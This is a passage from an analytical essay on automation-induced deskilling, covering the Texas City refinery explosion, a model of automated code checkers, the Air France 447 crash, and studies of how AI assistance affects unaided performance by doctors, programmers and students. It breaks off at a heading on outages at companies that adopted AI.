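A safeguard's failure can go unnoticed while other safeguards still work. Suppose a tower has four independent protections against overfilling, and each misses one overfill in ten. Together they miss one in 10,000. If three stop working, the last one still catches nine overfills out of ten, so the plant may run for years without an accident even though the chance of missing an overfill is 1,000 times higher. At Texas City, the main high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 on the morning of the explosion but the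 backup did not, and with one alarm already on, nobody noticed that the other had failed.

### Too few accidents to count

Major accidents may be hard to conceal, but they are so rare that a few years without one are weak evidence that operators have kept their skills. If accidents happen independently at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of having none in *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). At one accident in ten years, the chance of three years without an accident is *e*^(−0.3), or 74 percent. If the rate doubles to one in five years, the chance is still 55 percent.

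Suppose a manager initially thinks the rate is equally likely to have doubled or stayed the same. The last column of the table shows how much a run of clean years should change that opinion.

| Years without an accident | Chance at one accident in 10 years | Chance at one accident in 5 years | Probability that the rate has doubled, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 48% |
| 3 | 74% | 55% | 43% |
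| 5 | 61% | 37% | 38% |
| 10 | 37% | 14% | 27% |
| 20 | 14% | 2% | 12% |

Few managers stay long enough to learn much from such a record. Texas City had nine plant managers between 1997 and the Baker panel's report, five of them from 2001 to 2003. Even at the doubled rate, someone who runs a plant for one year has an 82 percent chance of having no accident. The consultants who surveyed the refinery in 2004 wrote that people found it more acceptable to save on maintenance because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch."

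The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel warned that time without an accident can also make people complacent. They come to rely on how they did things before and "can forget to be afraid."

Smaller, more frequent events show a change much more clearly. Leaks rose from 399 to 607, an increase of 208, whereas chance would typically produce a difference of about 32. Leaks may come in clusters, since one bad pipe can leak several times, but even if they always came in groups of four, the increase would be more than three times what chance typically produces. Better reporting could also have raised the number, although the refinery's safety plan listed under-reporting as a risk. A manager who watched leaks could have seen within two years a change that major accidents might not have revealed in twenty.

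### The problem of hindsight

After any disaster, investigators can find earlier warnings. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews about Texas City, and a search on that scale would probably turn up alarming memos at most large plants. The Baker panel found significant safety problems at all five of BP's American refineries, but only Texas City had a disaster like this. An accident is weak evidence of decline for the same reason that a few years without one are weak evidence of safety. In the earlier calculation, the chance of an accident within three years is 26 percent at the old rate and 45 percent at the doubled rate. An accident should therefore raise the manager's estimate of the probability that the rate has doubled from 50 percent to only about 64 percent.

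Records from before the accident answer part of this objection. The 2002 study, the 2003 audit and the 2005 survey show that people inside the company recognized the decline at the time. The 2002 follow-up study also attributed the refinery's poor condition to cuts in maintenance spending. It did so more than two years before the explosion, so it could not have been an attempt to explain the accident.

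Earlier comparisons with other plants are even more useful because they show whether the warnings were unusual. In 2004 Texas City ranked 79th out of 82 American refineries for the share of time its equipment was available. Over the previous five years, it had accounted for 45 percent of BP's refining losses from fires, explosions and similar accidents. It was also BP's largest refinery, which explains some of that share but not the low ranking. Records kept under fixed rules, such as those of leaks and tower levels, are also less prone to hindsight bias than memos, although investigators still chose afterward which ones to examine.

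These records cannot show that the 1999 cuts caused this particular accident. None of the warnings was specifically about the tower, and one of BP's safety reviews had ruled out overfilling it as a realistic danger. The vent stack's 1950s design would have been dangerous with any number of staff. To find out how often such cuts end in disaster, researchers would have to select a group of refineries when the cuts were made and follow all of them, including those that had no disaster.

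The evidence about skill is also less direct than the evidence about equipment. BP's records document the loss of trainers, courses and control-board jobs, but nobody tested the same operators before and after the cuts. The operator at the board had six years' experience there and had taken part in four startups in the previous five years. He may have failed to recognize an overfilled tower because the refinery never taught him how, not because he had lost the skill.

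## What makes the decline visible

Suppose two software companies each review 10,000 code changes a month. At both, an automated checker judges 9,990 correctly and passes the ten hardest to human reviewers. Reviewers at the first company have kept their skill and get nine of the ten right, while those at the second have lost most of theirs and get three right. The companies' results differ by six changes in 10,000, which no manager would notice. If the checker broke down for a day and the reviewers had to judge every change, the results could differ by as much as six changes in ten.

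### Four events that expose lost skill

The companies look alike because people do so little of the work unaided. Differences can appear when people have to do more of it unaided, or when a company loses the person who has been doing it well.

A failure of the automated system is the plainest example of an event that can reveal the decline. Everyone can see that the checker has stopped, but managers may not see how little the reviewers can do without it until faults reach customers.

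The system may also keep running while the work changes in ways it doesn't cover. Gan and Gan point out that a program can compile even when a scanner has failed to analyze its code, so a company can keep releasing software that the scanner hasn't checked. This is harder to notice than a breakdown because nothing stops. Something similar happened before the Hatfield derailment, when railway staff kept recording a new kind of rail break under the name of an old one.

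A rare procedure that the automation never covered, such as starting a plant by hand, exposes lost skill. Operators can often schedule such a procedure, unlike a breakdown, so they may have time to practice first.

Unlike the other events, the departure of the last expert adds no work. If colleagues had been taking their hardest cases to her, those cases start to go wrong when she leaves. If nobody had needed her help, the company loses its last skilled person but won't discover the loss until one of the other events occurs.

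### A better checker and a weaker fallback

The thought experiment does not explain why one company kept less skill. It may have been careless, but Gan and Gan show that a company can also end up with less skill through sensible decisions after it buys a better checker.

In their model, the checker and the reviewers examine the same changes and pool their evidence about how suspicious each one looks. Faulty changes look more suspicious on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"). The company rejects every change above a cutoff, and it chooses the cutoff so that it wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound changes. This false-alarm rate puts the cutoff 1.645 standard deviations above the average for sound changes, so:

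share of faulty changes detected = Φ(*d′* − 1.645)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If *d′* is 1.645, the company detects half of the faulty changes. Without the limit on false alarms, it could detect all of them by rejecting every change.

Evidence from independent sources adds up in squared units:

*d′*² = 0.25 + human skill + checker's contribution

The 0.25 stands for what people can see without special training, which is enough to detect about 13 percent of errors. The three checkers in the simulation contribute 2.25, 6.25 and 16.

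These formulas show why the same training improves detection less on an ordinary day when the checker is better. The first unit of human skill raises detection from 13 to 30 percent with no checker, from 47 to 59 percent with the weakest checker, from 82 to 86 percent with the intermediate one, and from 99.1 to 99.4 percent with the strongest.

Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that differ only in their checker. Each loses 15 percent of its human skill per period and decides how much practice and training to pay for. Practice is costly because people work more slowly than the automated system. Each organization bears all the harm from errors it misses, so it cannot gain by passing losses on to customers. It also knows that the checker will be unavailable 20 percent of the time in the long run.

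| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Detection while checker works | Detection when it first fails | After 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

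The organization with the strongest checker gives up all routine practice and keeps only a little training, because the first units of training require few resources. The organization misses 0.7 percent of errors while the checker works and 78.5 percent when it fails, which is not much better than the result for people with no special training.

The organization starts to rebuild its skill immediately, and the gap between it and the organization with the weakest checker shrinks from more than 50 percentage points to about 15 after five periods and 6 after ten. An average outage in the simulation lasts about eight periods, so the organization's skill is still reduced for much of a typical outage. The 21.5 percent is a worst case, after a long spell without a failure. The organization detects about 28 percent of errors in the first period on average across all simulated outages.

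In the model, the strongest checker is still worth having. In the long run, the organization that uses it misses 8.8 percent of all errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organization with the weakest checker, and its total cost per period is 62 percent lower. Its missed errors are concentrated in the outages, when it misses 41.3 percent of errors, compared with 23.0 percent for the other organization. The strongest checker is therefore a good choice if each missed error does the same harm whenever it occurs, but a bad one if many missed errors close together could bring down the whole service.

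Poor incentives weaken the fallback further. With the intermediate checker, an organization that bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46, and detects 23 percent of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50 percent. An organization can also detect more errors with the skill it has by accepting more false alarms during the outage. If the organization with the strongest checker rejected 20 percent of sound changes instead of 5 percent, it would detect 50.6 percent of errors when the checker first failed, but it would also delay a lot of good work.

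### Why average availability says little

Two checkers that are each available 80 percent of the time can leave reviewers with very different levels of skill when the checker fails. Suppose one fails at random, typically working for five periods and then going down for one or two, while the other typically works for 33 periods and then goes down for eight. If nobody practiced or trained while the checker worked, and skill faded by 15 percent a period, reviewers would have 44 percent of their skill left after five periods but less than 1 percent after 33.

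The pattern of failures also affects when training is most valuable. In the model, training that starts today begins to help in the next period. If failures are random, a failure today doesn't change the chance of one tomorrow, so with the intermediate checker, a first unit of skill is worth 2.46 in the model's units whether the checker is working or down. If failures persist, that unit is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it is down. The organization therefore has the strongest reason to train after the failure has begun, which is too late to help with the first errors.

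Longer outages do not always reduce skill, because they also give people more time to use it. In the simulation, an organization with random failures invests nothing in skill if it bears less than 6.1 percent of the harm from errors. With persistent failures, the threshold is 3.4 percent. A manager cannot tell from an availability figure of 80 percent whether failures are random or persistent.

### When the result fails

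The simulated numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate how any real organization behaves. The mechanism depends on people adding useful evidence while the checker works. If people mattered only when the checker failed, a better checker would not by itself reduce the value of their skill, and the company would have the same reason as before to prepare for an outage.

Skill and the checker must also be substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less useful. Some tools instead make skill more useful. For example, a scanner might list hundreds of possible faults that only an experienced engineer can sort. A better scanner could then make the engineer more valuable, and an organization that bought it might train more people.

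A strict limit on false alarms can also turn skill and a checker from substitutes into complements. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the first unit of skill raises detection by 8.0 percentage points without a checker, but by 9.1 points alongside a weak checker that contributes 1. A strict limit requires a high cutoff for flagging changes, and weak evidence leaves most faulty changes well below it. Each addition moves more of them close enough for the next to push them over. Gan and Gan prove that skill and a checker cannot be complements in this way at false-alarm rates above 2.28 percent. Even under stricter limits, a better checker leads to less investment in skill if the existing checker, together with untrained people, detects at least half of the errors, so the exception concerns weak checkers.

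In the simulation, errors arrive at a steady rate. In practice, a change to a computer system could disable the checker and introduce new faults at the same time, leaving people to catch more errors than usual without its help. The simulated organization also knows when its checker has failed. If a real organization doesn't notice the failure, people may go on trusting the checker and never begin to rebuild their skill.

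The model measures whether people detect an error, but it leaves out two other things that matter in an emergency: how quickly they respond and how well they understand the current situation. An aircraft accident in 2009 shows how much these can matter when an automated system hands back control without warning.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, the autopilot disconnected on an Air France Airbus A330 flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Less than four and a half minutes later, the aircraft hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board. The most detailed account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, which completed it after searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

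Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls switched to a backup mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

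The captain had left the cockpit about ten minutes earlier to rest. Of the two copilots in charge, the one flying had 2,936 flight hours and the one monitoring had 6,547. Several of the events that expose lost skill had happened at once. The automation had stopped, the probes had met conditions outside those in their certification tests, and the crew needed a rarely used procedure while the most senior pilot was away.

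The pilot flying said he had the controls, moved the sidestick sharply from side to side to stop the aircraft rolling, and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, but the pilot flying lowered the nose too little. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, 3,000 feet above its cruising altitude, and then fell.

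The false readings lasted 61 seconds at most on any display. By the time all three airspeeds were correct again, the stall warning had been sounding for about 15 seconds. The captain came back half a minute later, but neither he nor the copilots ever identified the stall. In the model of the automated checker, people recover much of their skill during an outage, but this crew had no chance to do so because their actions in the first minute decided the outcome.

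The pilots needed to do little in the first minute. In a simulation of the flight with no pilot input, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left while its pitch and altitude changed little. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots switch off the automatic systems and fly at a set pitch and thrust.

### Separating skill from surprise and design

BEA asked whether another crew would have responded the same way. It studied 13 other flights on which an Airbus A330 or the similar A340 lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising.

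| | The 13 other flights | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew identified unreliable airspeed | 9 of 13 | Both pilots called out a problem with the speeds |
| Crew applied the procedure | No sign of it on any flight | No |
| Stall warning sounded | 9 of 13 | Yes |
| Change in altitude | Within about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents | Climbed 3,000 feet, then fell to the ocean |
| Aircraft stayed within its flight limits | All 13 | No |

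Failing to use the procedure was therefore normal, so it cannot by itself explain why only this flight crashed. Some crews on similar flights did not think the procedure applied to them. Airbus had told Air France that pilots needed the memorized part only when safety was at risk, and it did not consider safety to be at risk in cruise. Many crews had also doubted the stall warning. Air France 447 differed from these flights in its long climb. Investigators could explain the first pull on the sidestick as a startled reaction, but they had only hypotheses about why the pilot kept pulling.

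Of the copilots' skills, their knowledge of stalls is the most likely to have decayed. They had practiced stalls in basic training and then in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the Airbus A320, about five years before the accident for the pilot flying and more than ten for his colleague. Their regular training afterward did not include stalls. An internal Air France safety review had found that the piloting abilities of some long-haul or newly trained pilots were "sometimes poor." But nobody had tested these two pilots on a high-altitude stall before the accident, so there is no baseline for measuring a decline.

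**Missing training.** The evidence is stronger that the copilots had never learned some of the skills they needed. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where a cruising aircraft is much closer to a stall than it is lower down. BEA concluded that pilots no longer got this practice in ordinary flying and that simulator training did not make up for it. This would count as deskilling if earlier generations of airline pilots had learned to fly by hand at high altitude, but BEA did not compare the generations.

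Recent practice was no guarantee either, because the two pilots had practiced the procedure for unreliable airspeed without learning to recognize when they needed it. The pilot flying had done a simulator exercise on it four months before the accident, and his colleague had done it six months before. In the exercise, the airspeed readings failed shortly after takeoff, the pilots expected it, and no failure messages appeared. Over the Atlantic, the readings failed at night in cruise, and the failure set off a string of messages.

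BEA considered the startle effect a major reason the pilots of Air France 447 lost control of the flight path and failed to understand what was happening. On another A330 in 2003, both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, but they pushed it down when the stall warning sounded and stayed within 600 feet of their altitude. Nearly all the pilots in the simulator study by Casner and colleagues also lowered the nose at the stall warning, but they knew they were in an experiment. Surprise probably made the accident more likely, but startled pilots can still recover.

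**Cockpit design.** The computers had detected the inconsistent airspeeds, but the pilots' screens showed no message about them. The flight director's steering cues disappeared and came back several times, and when the stall warning began, they indicated a slight nose-up input. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning and may have made that warning harder to notice.

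Later in the fall, the stall warning became misleading. The system treated its measurements of the wing's angle to the air as invalid whenever the measured airspeed dropped below 60 knots, and this silenced the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning returned. On at least two occasions he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped. This made the correct action seem wrong when recovery was already doubtful, but it cannot explain how the stall began.

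Of the four explanations, missing training and cockpit design have the most direct evidence, and both applied to many other crews. Surprise helps explain the first few seconds. Skill decay may have contributed to the failure to recognize a stall, but the accident is weak evidence of how much skill these pilots had lost.

Earlier flights had already exposed part of the problem. Air France pilots reported nine losses of reliable airspeed between May 2008 and March 2009, and the airline later found six more in its records. Because flights like these ended safely, Air France, Airbus and the authorities believed that the existing procedure kept the risk under control. None of them noticed that crews were not using it. An automation failure can therefore leave a weakness hidden unless someone examines what the crew did as well as how the flight ended. The companies concentrated on the probes. Air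 France decided in April 2009 to replace them across its long-haul Airbus fleet, and the first new ones arrived six days before the crash.

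## What AI assistance does to unaided performance

Researchers who study AI assistance can get a baseline, unlike the investigators of Air France 447. They can measure how people perform before a tool arrives, or compare its users with people who never get it. Several studies since 2025 have found that people do worse unaided after using AI. But they may do worse because they have lost a skill, never formed it, or are making less effort.

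In a hypothetical accounting office, the software fails on the last day of the month, and three bookkeepers have to reconcile the accounts by hand. Ruth did this every month until the office bought the software six years ago, and she has forgotten the steps. Daniel joined last year and never learned them. Ines knows the steps but gives up after ten minutes, because the software normally finishes in seconds. Old test results would distinguish Ruth from Daniel, and a bonus for correct accounts would probably help only Ines.

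Cases like Ruth's do occur. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes Tapani Rinta-Kahila's 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they had to work without it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. That system did not use AI, and studies of AI tools have so far covered much shorter periods.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

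The most discussed study of experts concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. Doctors look especially for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centers installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so doctors did not choose which patients got AI. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before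 the installation with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each center's first 100 examinations after the installation.

| Examinations without AI | Before the software arrived | After it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

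The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centers. In a comment published with the study, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the result "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", according to Scimex.

The later patients were younger, but this cannot account for much of the decline. Their median age was 59, down from 62, and doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over but only 15 percent of younger ones. The share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower the detection rate by six, and a three-year change in the median suggests a far smaller shift. The later group also included more men, who have adenomas more often. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found 31 percent lower odds of detection.

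The analysis could not fully adjust for differences between patients, because the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of them. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas than earlier patients of the same age and sex.

The doctors may also have been busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested workload as an alternative explanation because the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors in a hurry might inspect the bowel less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. But these figures cover only diagnostic examinations. Screening examinations had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown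 much less.

The five female doctors account for roughly two-thirds of the overall decline. They did about a quarter of the unaided examinations, and their detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate of the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. The researchers compared many subgroups, so the difference between the women and the men may be a coincidence, but the overall result still depends heavily on a handful of doctors.

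Margondai and colleagues summarize published criticism of the study, including the objection that neither adenomas per examination nor advanced adenomas declined significantly. The objection gets little support from adenomas per examination, which fell by 20 percent, almost the same proportion as the detection rate. That count varies more between patients, so a decline is harder to establish. Advanced adenomas held steady, but the doctors found only about 90 of them across both periods, too few to rule out a similar decline.

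Deskilling less easily explains why doctors also found fewer adenomas with the software on than they had before it arrived. Their detection rate was 28.4 percent before the software and 25.3 percent on days when they used it. If the software helped and the only other change was some loss of unaided skill, the rate with AI might well have matched or exceeded the original rate. A change in patients or workload would have lowered the rates both with and without AI. The software may also have helped very little. Margondai and colleagues cite an earlier trial that found no benefit from this type of tool. The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 percent is small enough to be chance, so it is not strong evidence for any of these explanations.

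Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from the same figures that earlier randomized trials may have overestimated how much AI raises detection. The doctors in those trials used AI on some patients and not on others, and using it may have made them worse on the patients they examined without it.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, lost skill is not the most likely reason. Three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. They also still practiced without AI, and the number of diagnostic examinations they did that way fell by only 18 percent, although the end of screening may have reduced their practice further. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI makes doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A habit of looking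 less carefully would lower detection even when AI was off, but would not affect the doctors' ability to recognize an adenoma.

### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial tested what happens after doctors stop using AI altogether (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimeters across, because the national registry already recorded this.

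| Share of examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which a less attentive doctor might be most likely to miss. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

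Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. An effect that disappears once people stop using AI would fit reduced attention better than lost skill.

A third study makes this explanation less convincing. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 doctors who performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, switching between working with and without AI as the Polish doctors had. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. Okumura's study was not randomized either, and Pedersen and colleagues note that the experience doctors gain over three years could hide a harmful effect of AI.

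The same problem affects the less experienced Norwegian doctors, who were learning throughout the trial. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) accounts for this by defining people as deskilled if their unaided decisions are worse than they would have been had they never received assistance. Suppose a trainee who finds polyps in 30 percent of patients would have reached 36 percent after another year of ordinary practice, but reaches only 33 percent after a year with AI. A before-and-after test would show an improvement of three percentage points, but the trainee is deskilled by this definition because 33 percent is three points lower than ordinary practice would have produced. The definition covers both lost skill and skill that never formed, so it measures the total harm but doesn't show which occurred.

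Reviewers do not consider the question settled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the colonoscopy results inconsistent. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that researchers need more studies to confirm the effect.

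### Developers learning a new library

Randomized experiments provide stronger evidence that AI can keep people from forming a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All could search the web, and half could also ask a chat assistant that saw their code and could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

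The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27. The paper describes this as a 17 percent difference, though it is closer to 15 percent of the available points. The gap equals 0.74 standard deviations, but with only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, but everyone in it completed both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

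The groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code. A typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while a typical participant with AI ran into one. Some of these errors occur only when a programmer misunderstands how Trio works, so people who had to fix them learned something that the AI group could skip.

These programmers were new to Trio, so they had no skill with it to lose. More than half had at least seven years of programming experience, and the AI users scored lower at every level of experience. AI can therefore interfere with learning whenever the work requires something new, even in the middle of a career.

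Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
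| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as the programmers without AI, who averaged 67 percent. The 12 in the bottom three rows averaged 33 percent. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference. The people who avoided the loss had worked to understand the code, including some who had let the assistant write it.

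But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and the groups are tiny. Better or more curious programmers may have asked more about concepts and would have scored well anyway. To find out whether a way of using AI protects learning, researchers have to assign it at random.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who practiced mathematics with an unrestricted AI tutor did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without the tutor. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did 127 percent better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam. The trial is better evidence that the form of assistance matters than the programmers' self-chosen habits are, although it comes from teenagers in a classroom.

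Shen and Tamkin's experiment lasted about an hour, and its participants had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs had depended on it. In two early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, so for the main study the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. They expect larger losses with newer coding agents, which require less human involvement than a chat assistant, but they did not test one.

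### Giving up sooner

The third explanation, lower effort, matters most in a set of experiments with 1,222 participants. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments, in which people solved fraction problems or answered reading questions online. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-5. The assistant already had the solution to each fraction problem, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes at most, the researchers removed the assistant and everyone worked on three more problems alone. They could skip any problem.

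| Results on the last three problems | Solved: after AI / without AI | Skipped: after AI / without AI | Answered wrongly: after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions (305 people analyzed) | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 23% / 15% |
| Experiment 2, fractions (585) | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 19% / 16% |
| Experiment 3, reading (168) | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 16% / 10% |

The wrong answers in the last column are the remainder after subtracting the other two columns. In each experiment, skipped problems make up roughly half of the AI group's shortfall, so the lower scores partly reflect people who did not try. The rest could come from carelessness or weaker skill.

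The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but AI users could meet that threshold by asking for answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only six of the 191 with AI, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

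In the second experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for people who asked for hints or clarification and 77 percent for the comparison group. Liu and colleagues conclude that the harm is concentrated among people who take direct answers, but warn that these comparisons do not establish cause.

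Their own data show why the warning is necessary. People who had AI but said they never used it solved 89 percent of the problems, 12 points more than the comparison group, although both had worked without AI. Access to an assistant they didn't use is unlikely to have improved their fraction skills, so they were probably abler or more motivated from the start. By the same reasoning, people who took direct answers may have been less able or less motivated. The groups had scored about equally on the initial test, but it had only three easy problems.

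Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using AI, neither of which requires any loss of mathematical ability. First, getting answers from an assistant in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. Second, people miss the chance to find out what they can do by themselves.

The experiments may also have made it unusually easy to stop trying, because participants' pay did not depend on correct answers. An engineer with a failed server has stronger reasons to persist, so the rates of skipping may not carry over to serious work. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) adds that a drop in performance measured immediately after people lose access to AI may reflect motivation or adjustment to the new conditions.

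### From ten minutes to several years

Something other than forgetting must explain most of the effect, because people do not forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. The shortfall in the second experiment was 0.20 standard deviations. At the average rate of skill decay in earlier research, accuracy would take about two and a half months without practice to fall that far.

The AI users probably scored lower partly because the comparison group had just practiced. Its members had worked through 11 fraction problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many AI users had copied answers. The AI users could therefore score lower without having become worse. People who took direct answers did score 11 points lower on the final problems than on the initial test, while the comparison group's score barely changed. But two of the three final problems were harder than anything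 in the initial test, and practice may have made up for the added difficulty only in the comparison group.

Researchers also cannot estimate the effect of many sessions by adding up the effects of each one. If each session did permanent damage of 0.20 standard deviations, an average person who used AI every working day would fall below about 84 percent of the original group in a week. The effect must either fade between sessions or stop growing, and Liu and colleagues did not retest anyone later to find out which.

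The short experiments identify behavior that could cause harm over years. Someone who gives up sooner and asks for answers more often will practice less, and will eventually lose skill or fail to gain it. To show that this happens, researchers would have to follow people through months of ordinary use and test them after a break from AI, giving them a reason to try hard and a few warm-up problems.

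Few studies come close to testing whether AI assistance degrades unaided performance over time. Liu and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework still performed worse afterward. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy, measured immediately after they used AI, declined over several weeks. The study had no comparison group without AI, so boredom or harder material could also explain the decline. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) used several years of data on competitive programmers and found that newer users practice differently, in a way consistent with AI assistance. The paper states that its tests do not establish AI as the cause.

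### Evidence against a general decline

Some studies have found no harm, and in some cases people have learned from AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people immediately, but the researchers detected neither a later loss of skill nor a lasting gain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practiced empathic communication while an AI system evaluated and guided them. On most measures, they improved by almost one standard deviation. These participants did the practicing themselves, which may be why they learned more than people who let an AI system do the task.

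Margondai and colleagues point to earlier technologies that raised similar fears. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults linked the use of technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That link is weak evidence that technology protects cognition, because people whose minds are declining may stop using computers. The calculator studies are more relevant, but a calculator's user still decides which calculation to do, while an AI system can make that decision too. Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether this difference matters.

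Gan and Gan propose an experiment that could show how AI assistance affects the unaided performance of people who check the work of automated systems. An organization would give its teams a checking tool in random order, and researchers would compare the unaided work of teams that had it with that of teams still waiting. In Poland, all four centers installed the software within three weeks of one another, and the national screening program stopped soon afterward, so researchers could not separate the effects of the two events. If the centers had started several months apart, researchers could have measured the effect of the program's end alone at the centers still waiting for the software. Gan and Gan would also give some randomly chosen teams extra training, to test whether replacing the lost practice prevents the decline.

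## Outages at companies that cut engineers and adopted AI

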